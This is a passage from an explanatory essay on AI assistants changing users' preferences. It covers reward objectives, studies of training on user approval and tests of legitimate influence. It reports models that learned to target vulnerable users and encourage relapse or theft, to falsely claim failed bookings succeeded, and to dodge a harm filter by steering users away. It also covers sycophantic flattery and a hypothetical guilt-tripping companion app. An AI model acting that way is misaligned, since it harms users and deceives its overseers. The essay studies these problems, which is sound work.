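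Initial reward can also push a person away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it. The assistant is scored by his original ambition, so its best plan is to encourage him. Derek becomes a poet and no longer wants to be one, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still scored the same way. By his new ratings, he loses 10 points in every round.

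This doesn't happen to Dana, because coaching is what she rates highest in January and also what keeps her wanting to learn. Getting what he wanted makes Derek stop wanting it. Some people who sacrifice happiness for an ambition are glad they did, but Derek is not glad once he is a poet, so their example is not a good reason to give him his poems anyway. The assistant would also carry on however miserable he became.

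Derek does no better if we judge in hindsight. Under final reward, the best plan is to encourage him until the last round and then stop. He goes back to being an ambitious man who isn't a poet, and he rates his years of writing poetry highly, using preferences he didn't have when he wrote it.

### Judging by life without the assistant

Natural-shifts reward uses the ratings Dana would have had in each round with no assistant. Unlike initial reward, it lets her preferences develop, but it doesn't reward the assistant for steering them in a convenient direction. Without the assistant she would keep her January ratings throughout, so coaching scores highest, with 30. If she started in September, she would want a finished report once and then, under the rules of the example, want to learn again. The best plan would be to write one report and coach her in the other four rounds, for a total of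 32.

Suppose instead that deadlines would have turned Dana against writing by the fourth month whatever the assistant did. Natural-shifts reward would then favour three rounds of coaching and two written reports, which seems a sensible way to respect a change that was coming anyway. But the plan depends on what she would have wanted in a year that never happened. Natural-shifts reward also fails for Derek. Left alone, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so the assistant would encourage him just as it does under initial reward.

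Under constrained real-time reward, the assistant may maximise the real-time sum, but only with policies that let Dana's ratings develop exactly as they would have without the assistant. This rules out writing reports in the early rounds, which would change how her ratings develop, so coaching again scores highest, with 30.

Coaching passes only because the example assumes that it leaves Dana in the same state as having no assistant would. Good coaching would probably give her a taste for writing that she would never have picked up alone. That would also change how her ratings develop, so the constraint would forbid it, even though it's exactly what she asked for in January. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to do nothing. They point out that influencing the user may be the main reason to build a tutoring system or therapy chatbot.

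Privileged reward needs no baseline because the developer chooses one cognitive state and scores everything by it. If the developer picks Dana's state in January, the assistant coaches her, and if the developer picks her state in September, it writes her reports. The state could also be one she never reaches, such as that of an ideally informed Dana. The objective is sound if the developer chooses well, but it leaves the choice entirely to the developer. Even a good choice can go wrong as in Derek's case, because serving a set of ratings may require moving the person away from them.

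### Requiring every Dana to agree

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, uses every set of ratings Dana could come to have instead of choosing one of her states. A policy must first be unambiguously desirable, which means it scores at least as high as the assistant's absence under every set of ratings. Pareto efficiency then removes any remaining policy if another is better by at least one set of ratings and no worse by the others.

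| Plan over five rounds | Score by January ratings | Score by September ratings | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 0 | No: coaching beats it on both |
| Coach five times | 30 | 5 | Yes |
| Coach four times, write one report | 26 | 12 | Yes |
| Coach three times, write two reports | 22 | 19 | Yes |
| Coach twice, write three reports | 18 | 26 | No: worse than absence by January ratings |

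By Dana's January ratings, each coaching session gains 2 points over absence and each written report loses 2. The assistant can therefore write a report only if it offsets the loss with a coaching session, which allows at most two reports in five rounds, in any order. ParetoUD is the only one of the eight that allows a mixture when Dana starts in January, and three months of coaching with two finished reports in the busiest months is roughly what a considerate colleague might offer her. ParetoUD also never compares January points with September points, so halving all her September ratings doesn't change which mixtures it allows.

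But it doesn't determine which of the three allowed plans to use, and they differ greatly when judged by September's preferences. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily and suggest that rules for sharing gains fairly between people might be adapted to share them between one person's states.

A bigger problem appears if Dana is slightly prouder of working alone and in January rates having no assistant 7 instead of 4. Absence then scores 35 by her January ratings, and any coaching or written report lowers the total, so the assistant isn't allowed to help. Even September's Dana, who rates absence 0 and a finished report 8, gets no help in any round. One set of ratings is enough to block a plan, even if a person would hold those ratings only if someone had misled her. The change matters much less under real-time reward, where absence beats writing by 35 to 34 over five rounds, ties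 with it over six, and loses from the seventh.

Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and that requiring agreement from every possible state makes alignment trivial unless the developer adds some view about which changes are good. They offer no measurements, but the change from 4 to 7 shows how easily inaction can result. Carroll and colleagues accept that excessive caution is the main drawback, but say that if no action passes, that may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

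ParetoUD doesn't always prevent the assistant from acting. In another of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the assistant can encourage either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to encourage either one. So it can permit influence that changes someone a great deal, provided that every version of the person prefers it to being left alone.

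Kanwal and Tran's own proposal includes a looser test, reflective endorsement, which is met if the person, with the preferences she has at the end, would not reject what happened. Both extremes pass this test in Dana's case, because she ends up wanting to learn if the assistant coaches her and wanting her reports written if it writes them, and she approves of what it did either way. Kanwal and Tran combine the test with other limits, such as one on conflict between a person's immediate wants and longer-term values, and those limits would have to distinguish the two plans.

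### Why the objectives disagree

If the example starts in January, four of the eight objectives favour coaching and two favour writing every report. The result for privileged reward depends on which reward is privileged, and ParetoUD allows some of each. This count tells us little about Dana because it depends on where the example begins. If she starts in September, real-time, final, initial and myopic reward all favour writing every report. Constrained real-time reward favours coaching from the first round, and natural-shifts reward favours it after one written report.

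No objective is reliably better across other examples either. Final reward gives the assistant the strongest incentive to change Dana, but it avoids the clickbait that natural-shifts reward would allow, because it scores the outcome by the preferences of the reader at the end, who is disappointed. The assistant leaves Derek alone under real-time reward, which Carroll and colleagues think is right, but makes him a poet under initial reward, the objective that protects Dana's January preferences. They stress that these are their own moral judgements and that readers may disagree.

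Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that no formula of this kind could get every case right. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, but he would if he became a conspiracy theorist. In another, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is slumped on the sofa. She doesn't want the nudge at the time, but favours it once she is energised. The researchers give both cases the same ratings and rules for how the person changes. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only those ratings and rules must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about at least one.

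One could object that a better model would include whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues agree in part but doubt that anyone could list and measure everything that matters. Still, it is fairly clear that one missing factor is why a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on training AI systems with people's unstable moral judgements, argues that the right preference to align with depends on this reason. None of the eight formulas includes it. Dana's numbers would be identical whether she gave up writing because she had learned what the job was really about or because she was tired and the paragraph was already there.

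The formulas also leave out Dana's view of being changed. She can rate coaching and finished reports, but not the change from wanting one to wanting the other. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions score such changes directly. If January's Dana could rate losing her wish to learn at −20, real-time reward would favour coaching by 30 to 14. September's Dana might rate the same change at +20, and the developer would again have to choose whose rating to use.

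Examples this small can show that each objective can fail, which is all Carroll and colleagues claim for them. They can't show how often or how badly real systems fail, and an objective that fails for Derek might work well for nearly everyone who uses an assistant to write reports. In the model, the developer also knows every set of ratings and exactly how the assistant's actions change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their case, because choosing between objectives remains hard even with perfect knowledge. That is convincing about the choice, but a real assistant has to learn during training that giving up a few points now will earn more later, and it might never learn this when the ratings are noisy and the difference is only 34 points against 30.

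## What models learn when they are trained on user approval

A real assistant has no table of ratings to plan from, so it learns by trial and error which replies score well. It can earn a better score from Dana without helping her more in two ways. It can exploit a weakness she already has, such as a liking for praise, by telling her that a muddled draft is excellent. Or it can change what she wants, as the finished paragraphs did, so that she comes to prefer a service that is easier to provide. Training on approval could in principle produce either, but nearly all the evidence so far is about exploitation.

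### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first paper to show that training a language model on its users' approval can teach it to manipulate them. Companies have good reasons to want such training, because users' ratings are free, unlike those of paid raters, and reflect what each user likes. These ratings usually come as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of answers to compare.

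The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further in rounds. In each round, the model talked to a new batch of users simulated by a second language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They stopped when the ratings levelled off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations, covering four settings and 28 variants.

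| Setting | Variants | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | 4 | News of a successful booking, although the booking tool always failed | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 8 | Persuading the user to act, because the action then went well | Leave out the risks |
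| Political questions | 4 | Agreement with the user | Agree with even extreme views |

The original model mostly behaved well, and the method found better-scoring replies only by random variation. Harmful replies still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation after training, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit mentions selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The model calls her plan clever and tells her to keep an eye on the stock. Three Gemma-2 models from Google learned similar behaviour, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

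Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem don't want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues varied how many users in the therapy setting would reward it. When only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Training favors this behavior because harmful replies raise the ratings from the 2% without lowering those from the other 98%, as long as the model can tell the two groups apart. That was easy in this experiment because the notes on each exploitable user described someone gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

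The researchers had put that cue there themselves, so they tested others. With half of the users exploitable, they replaced the descriptions with favourite colours, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the red group even faster. In another version the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by the rest of the conversation. It often confused the groups, and its conversations were harmful with 75% of exploitable users and 20% of the others. A system trained this way needs some sign of which users are vulnerable, though nobody has to label them.

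Williams and colleagues also asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning before it replied. One simulated user had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of falling asleep at work. When the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model's written reasoning included validating his beliefs to keep him coming back, and it told him to take a small dose. When the notes kept the same history but described him as willing to examine what his addiction did to his family, the model urged him not to relapse.

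The evidence that the model intended to create dependence is weak. Its written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by the user's own wellbeing. The researchers obtained this reasoning with a prompt that repeatedly pressed the model for its deepest motives, and they warn that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. The change in the advice is much better evidence of what the model learned, and it shows that the model came to treat signs of dependence as a reason to say what the user would reward.

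### Why the safeguards only partly worked

When Williams and colleagues continued safety training alongside the training on ratings, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, even with standard examples of safe and unsafe answers making up to 75% of the training data. The added data did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the extra training had worked. But the tests had barely detected the problem before the data was added, probably because the model misbehaved in particular situations with particular users, and the test questions did not resemble those situations.

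The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. They gave it either a generic instruction, a written set of principles or a harm scale from 1 to 5, and in a fourth version they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, and those it let through were at worst borderline. Training on them still taught the model to give clearly harmful replies. One likely reason is that the most indulgent of the permitted replies kept getting the highest ratings, so each round of training pushed the model a little further toward indulgence.

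In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed the subtler nudges, which stayed in the training data. The filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travellers will discover a false confirmation when they reach the airport, but people who have changed their minds about a trip may never learn that the booking tool was broken. The judge could see the failed booking attempts, and its instructions described hiding such errors as deception, so it had more help than a judge would often get in practice.

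*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) concludes that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how the training environment is designed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a constraint that prevents a model from agreeing more with users' views as training proceeds, but otherwise keeps it as close as possible to the model that unconstrained training would produce. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists two further approaches, rewards aimed specifically at deception and signals from a model's monitoring of itself.

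Such a fix addresses only the behaviour its designers have defined. A limit on agreement would help with the political questions, but it would not obviously stop the model from talking someone out of a trip, since that involves disagreeing with them. It would also not affect the finished paragraphs the assistant offers Dana, which don't agree with anything she has said.

### What the simulated users could not show

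The simulated users had fixed tastes. The language model that played them followed the same kind of instructions from the first round to the last, and no user had a second conversation. The experiment therefore shows a model exploiting existing weaknesses. Williams and colleagues describe it the same way, calling the behaviour "feedback gaming" and avoiding the established term "feedback tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes to users' preferences or values. They add that the mathematics of changing reward functions could also describe some of their cases.

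The advice setting comes closest to a change in the user. In one of its conversations, someone stressed by work asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. Replies that left out the risks made such users more likely to go ahead, and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. But the researchers had decided in advance that the harmful action would go well, which they admit is unrealistic. The model influenced what the user did, but the ratings rose because of this scripted outcome, not because the user's preferences had changed.

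A change like Dana's also takes longer than these conversations did. Under real-time reward, writing her reports overtakes coaching only in the fourth month, and a training method that looks one or two replies ahead can't account for this. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase much. They expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective. That worry is reasonable, but their results aren't evidence for or against it.

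The results also don't show how often real training would go wrong. The researchers answer that a small minority of exploitable users is enough to cause the problem, so the simulation only has to be realistic about a few people. This is a good argument, since some people do reward flattery and nobody can rate an error they can't see. But a real developer collects patchy ratings from users who respond inconsistently, and combines them with other training signals, any of which might cancel the effect of a 2% minority. Williams and colleagues did no experiments with real users, partly because of the cost and partly because deploying such models would raise ethical problems. They point to concurrent work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, though in lower-stakes tasks.

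### What happened with real ratings

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model on people's actual reactions to its messages. Users had often reacted to friendly goodbyes with a heart, and the model began to overuse goodbyes. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in a version trained moderately on this signal, and to 2.8% in one trained more aggressively, which sometimes repeated the word over and over. Adjusting the signal's weight limited the problem but did not remove it. This is much less serious than encouraging a drug relapse, and the model had probably learned only that hearts and goodbyes tend to occur together, rather than how to exploit anyone's weakness.

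*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems in a conversational system that developers repeatedly improved in live use. They built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. These predictions ranked successive versions of the system much as the ordinary reward model did, but the developers decided against training on them directly and instead used them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when replies often contain thanks and good wishes, so the signal favoured flattery. Users also tended to skip clarifying questions and rate the concrete answer that came later, so the signal favoured long answers over questions.

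The bias against questions matters for Dana because her coaching consisted mostly of questions. If users rate concrete answers and ignore questions, a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will learn to offer finished paragraphs, even to people who would choose questions if asked, as Dana would have in January. This can happen even if nobody dislikes coaching. The offers may then change what Dana wants, an effect the training neither measured nor aimed for.

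The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company completed the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

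In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback. It later added that the update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

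OpenAI's checks before release had looked good, but they included no specific test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to the replies that took their side.

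This episode also looks like exploitation, because people already liked agreement and the update gave them more of it. Three days is a short time to change anyone's preferences, and OpenAI published nothing about whether users wanted different things afterwards. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing what a user wants, as in the calculations for Dana.

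### Approval in 1.5 million Claude conversations

The most extensive data on what users approve of come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Their three categories follow this division:

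- Reality distortion, where the assistant might lead someone to believe something false, for instance by confirming that a government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion, where someone hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, where someone hands over decisions or actions that express their values, for instance by sending a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

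Since a transcript rarely reveals what a person values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. They report that over 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. They caution against treating the results as precise estimates.

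Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, though, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The most common route to reality distortion was sycophantic validation, in which the user typically asked for confirmation and then built on it.

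A smaller number of conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and acted on them. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs of harm involving beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of harm involving actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message don't usually come back to tell the assistant.

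Dana's September requests would hardly register in this study. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They also rated signs of reliance, such as being unable to get through the day without the assistant, and found that distortion was more common where these signs were stronger. But they examined each conversation separately, so they could not have followed a change like Dana's.

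To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues sampled over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, while a release is sudden. Users may also have become more willing to reveal personal difficulties. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, people may have rated fewer ordinary conversations, so that troubled ones made up more of the sample. The researchers could not determine which of these causes mattered.

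In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations. The proportion was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, which suggests that these users did not notice anything wrong. It was well below average when users had apparently acted against their values, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases.

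Sharma and colleagues interpret this finding cautiously. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so someone who gave a thumbs-up after fifty messages may have been pleased with something other than the message that confirmed a suspicion. The ratings also don't show how the same person would have rated a reply that challenged them, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The finding should still concern anyone who trains on such ratings, because rewarding whatever users approve of would reward many of these conversations too.

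The study doesn't establish that Claude changed anyone's preferences. Users commonly looked for validation and got it, which suggests that the assistant was satisfying a wish they already had. Sharma and colleagues mention that the ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. Some of the users who adopted conspiracy theories do seem to have changed their beliefs during the conversation, and a person's ratings depend partly on their beliefs. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that an assistant changed the person who judges it, but there is no comparison group to show what these users would have believed without it.

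Developers don't usually train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, Anthropic's version of the reward model described earlier. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to choose the best reply from larger and larger groups of these. The share of disempowering replies among its choices should rise with group size if it favoured them and fall if it penalised them.

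The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. The preference model did not favour them, as users' raw ratings seem to, but it did not discourage them either. This is some evidence that training on a broader standard than user approval removes part of the problem. However, the artificial conversations do not represent ordinary use, and the model that classified the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes classified replies differently when there was no apparent difference between them, or when they gave identical advice and one only added "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues suggest training preference models to take users' empowerment into account explicitly, because otherwise the outcome depends on whatever else the training rewards.

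## Which influences on preferences are legitimate

A chatbot that talks someone into gambling and a tutor who gets a child to like algebra both change what a person wants, but most people would object only to the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues argue that the ratings used for training don't capture this difference.

### Why the ratings cannot tell

Their examples were Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, and Diana, slumped on the sofa. Both at first rate being left alone at 10 and being influenced at −100. Afterwards, they rate being left alone at −100 and being influenced at 100. Because Bob and Diana give the same ratings, a formula based on these ratings must treat them alike.

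This is a problem only if the right answers in the two cases differ. Carroll and colleagues say that intuitions about the cases conflict at least partially, and they assume for the sake of argument that nudging Diana is right. They themselves rate the nudge as hard to judge and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable, since she may have good reasons for not wanting to be bothered. If a system should leave both of them alone, a cautious formula gets both cases right. But the same numbers would fit a pupil who hates mathematics until a tutor gets her interested. Few people think teachers should stop teaching whenever a child would rather they did, so the argument still works with the pupil in Diana's place.

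As in Dana's case, the numbers leave out why the change happened. Showing Bob a forged document and showing him a sound argument would count as the same action if both changed him in the same way and he rated them alike. A developer who wants to penalise forgery can fix this by having the model record which documents were forged. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole sequence of events can be rewritten as an ordinary, fixed reward function if the model keeps the full history. But the developer must already have decided that forgery matters, and nothing in Bob's ratings supports that decision.

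### Four cases

Researchers and philosophers have proposed several tests of legitimate influence. They are easier to compare on particular cases, all of them invented here:

- Priya is twelve and dislikes mathematics. A tutoring program chooses exercises that are always slightly harder than the last ones she solved, and within a year she does puzzles for fun.
- Leo talks to a companion app every evening. When he says good night, it tells him how lonely it will be and asks what it did wrong. He stays longer, and comes to feel that he ought to.
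- Dana, in a blunter version of her story, asks for coaching and gets a finished report every month. By autumn she no longer wants the coaching.
- Marek has written the reports at another charity for ten years and enjoys it. He asks an assistant to check his figures, later to draft a section, and eventually to draft the whole report. It does the work well, points out what it is unsure of, never flatters him and never offers more than he asked for. After a year he doesn't want to write a report alone, and when the service fails one day he misses his deadline instead of trying.

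### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Before leading the work on Bob and Diana, Micah Carroll tried with other colleagues to define manipulation by an AI system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition might use and the problems with each.

Content-selection algorithms can have an incentive to influence people. But a system may have this incentive and never learn to act on it, or could manipulate someone by chance without having it.

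Intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends to do something if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Under this definition, a system can have intent without having a mind, and its designers are still responsible for what it does. One possible test is to change how people respond to the system and see whether it adapts in a way that keeps its influence over them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same idea to interpret the word "purposefully" in the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent.

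Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. People who know about the influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't.

There is some evidence that hiding an influence makes it stronger. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface flagged manipulative tactics as they appeared and named the objective the tactics might serve. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 78% less towards what the model was pushing. The experiment measured beliefs, not preferences, over a single conversation. The warnings also made people think the model less reliable and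 less ethical, so the drop may partly reflect general distrust rather than resistance to a tactic they had recognised.

The effect shrank but did not vanish, and Leo's case shows why awareness may not be enough. Smith and colleagues list guilt and appeals for sympathy among the tactics that AI systems use. Leo may know that the app acts hurt to keep him talking and still feel too guilty to leave. He hasn't agreed to this, so Carroll, Chan and colleagues' rule would class it as coercion, not persuasion. But they also cite a definition of coercion as limiting a person to one acceptable choice, and Leo can close the app at any time. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who hold that people can be manipulated even when they know exactly how it works, which seems right about Leo. *Strengthening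 the EU AI Act* takes a middle position, treating covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

Harm is the hardest of the four to define without taking a moral position. One definition says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. This again depends on what would have happened without the action, and on a view of what "better off" means. Influence that bypasses people's reasoning can also do good. For example, making organ donation the default on registration forms can greatly increase registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out.

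Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Priya's program would then be manipulative, since its purpose is to change how she thinks about mathematics. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a person could meaningfully consent to such influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

### How the change came about

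Another approach starts with changes that people generally welcome, such as learning, and asks what makes the process acceptable. Franklin and colleagues describe one answer, from the philosopher Ben Colburn, that hidden techniques are wrong because they leave people with preferences whose origins they can't correctly understand. On this account, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

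A more demanding version requires that the person helped steer the change. She should be able to notice what is happening, ask whether she likes where it is going, and stop. Priya can do this, as far as any twelve-year-old can. If she decides that puzzles are boring, the program doesn't make that hard to say. Leo is worse off because he feels guilty again every time he tries to step back, so the influence weakens the ability he needs to question it.

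The same reasoning counts against preventing change. John Stuart Mill defended liberty partly because people are often wrong about what matters and need room to find out. Suppose Dana's assistant recorded "reports on time" as her goal and organised all her work around it. If she had kept drafting, she might have noticed that she always lingered over the tenants' stories, and discovered that she wanted to do casework. The assistant would have no reason to leave room for that discovery, because it isn't part of the recorded goal. It removes occasions on which she might have found new values, though it doesn't pull her back towards her old ones as the assistants in Tomašev and colleagues' simulation do.

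But a change in preferences can be legitimate even if the person didn't steer it. Ashton and Franklin mention that chronic illness can alter what people want to want. Patients don't choose or guide this change, but their new priorities still count. A defender of the test could reply that it applies to whoever causes a change, and nobody causes an illness. This is a good reply, but it limits the test to the other party's conduct. Marek's case would then seem to pass, since his assistant behaved impeccably and he could have stopped at any point.

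### Whether the person consents to being changed

Ashton and Franklin think that studying causes alone isn't enough to separate welcome preference changes from unwelcome ones, because one person may welcome a change that another does not. They look instead at people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. People also care how their preferences are changed. Someone who dislikes mushrooms might be glad to be won over by a good risotto but appalled if it were done by hypnosis.

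They propose that a recommender system able to predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask whether the user is comfortable with that change before showing the item. They model this on film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content in advance but doesn't predict how the film will affect them. The proposal needs much better predictions than anyone can now make. No assistant could have told Dana in February that one more paragraph would reduce her wish to write by a certain amount.

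The result of the test is clear in Dana's case, because in January she said how she wanted to change. Priya's case is harder because she dislikes mathematics and may not want to like it. Her parents and teachers can agree on her behalf, as adults usually do in education, but that isn't her own consent.

Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the main objection, that a system could set out to change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their full approval. They think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for dinner without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily a system could change meta-preferences.

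Franklin and colleagues point out that asking what people would want with full information, enough time and no pressure already expresses a meta-preference for calm reflection. Some people feel that their true preferences show in the more emotional parts of their lives. A weak meta-preference also shouldn't always override a strong ordinary preference. If Dana vaguely wishes that she enjoyed writing but badly wants her evenings free, it isn't obvious that the assistant should act on the vague wish.

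Consent also depends on who asks for it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answers into account. They add that some users' answers conflict directly with platforms' interests.

### What the assistant is there to do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focus on the assistant's job rather than the user's mind. Besides their ideal of a good general-purpose assistant, they propose that AI systems with narrower uses meet standards specific to their task, context or role. They argue that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards, not derive them by adding up everyone's preferences. They expect many AI systems with many sets of norms, instead of one system that serves humanity's combined preferences.

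Roles explain some judgements that are hard to explain with the other tests. Priya's program is supposed to change her because its role is to teach. The same finished report is good work from a ghostwriter but bad work from a writing coach. Roles also come with different rules about dependence. In *Autonomy by Design* (2025), Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez observe that patients depend on their therapists to some extent, but that therapists have a duty to help them recover their autonomy. A secretary has no duty to keep an employer in practice at typing.

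The purpose of Leo's companion is less clear. A friend who sulked whenever Leo went to bed would be a bad friend. But the company could say that the app plays a character with feelings, and that its users chose it for this reason.

Some roles are also bad. A casino host who keeps a gambler cheerful and at the table is doing the job well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that nobody should treat a role as legitimate until the people affected by it have agreed to its standards, and gamblers' families might not agree to this one. But then legitimacy depends on the agreement, and it would be hard to identify such an agreement for general-purpose assistants, which can move between coaching, ghostwriting and companionship in a single afternoon or, like Dana's, have two of these roles at once.

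### Keeping one's skills and values

Buijsman and colleagues focus mainly on people who make decisions with AI support, such as doctors and managers. They ask whether the support leaves people able to govern themselves within their own field of work. They divide this ability into competence and authenticity.

Competence means being able to make informed judgements in the field, including about when to trust the tool. Radiologists learn to recognise the ways a scanner can fail, for example when a patient stops holding their breath. AI errors usually come without such warning signs, so users who have lost their own skills may not notice when the output is wrong.

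Authenticity means that the values a person acts on are really her own. Buijsman and colleagues find little agreement among philosophers about what makes a change of values authentic, so they propose a minimum condition. The person must be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is.

This condition is easy to violate without anyone lying. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the assistant's view. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it contradicted it. The experiment didn't follow people long enough to show a lasting change of values. Buijsman and colleagues argue that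 many such small shifts could add up over time, which is plausible but goes beyond what the experiment tested.

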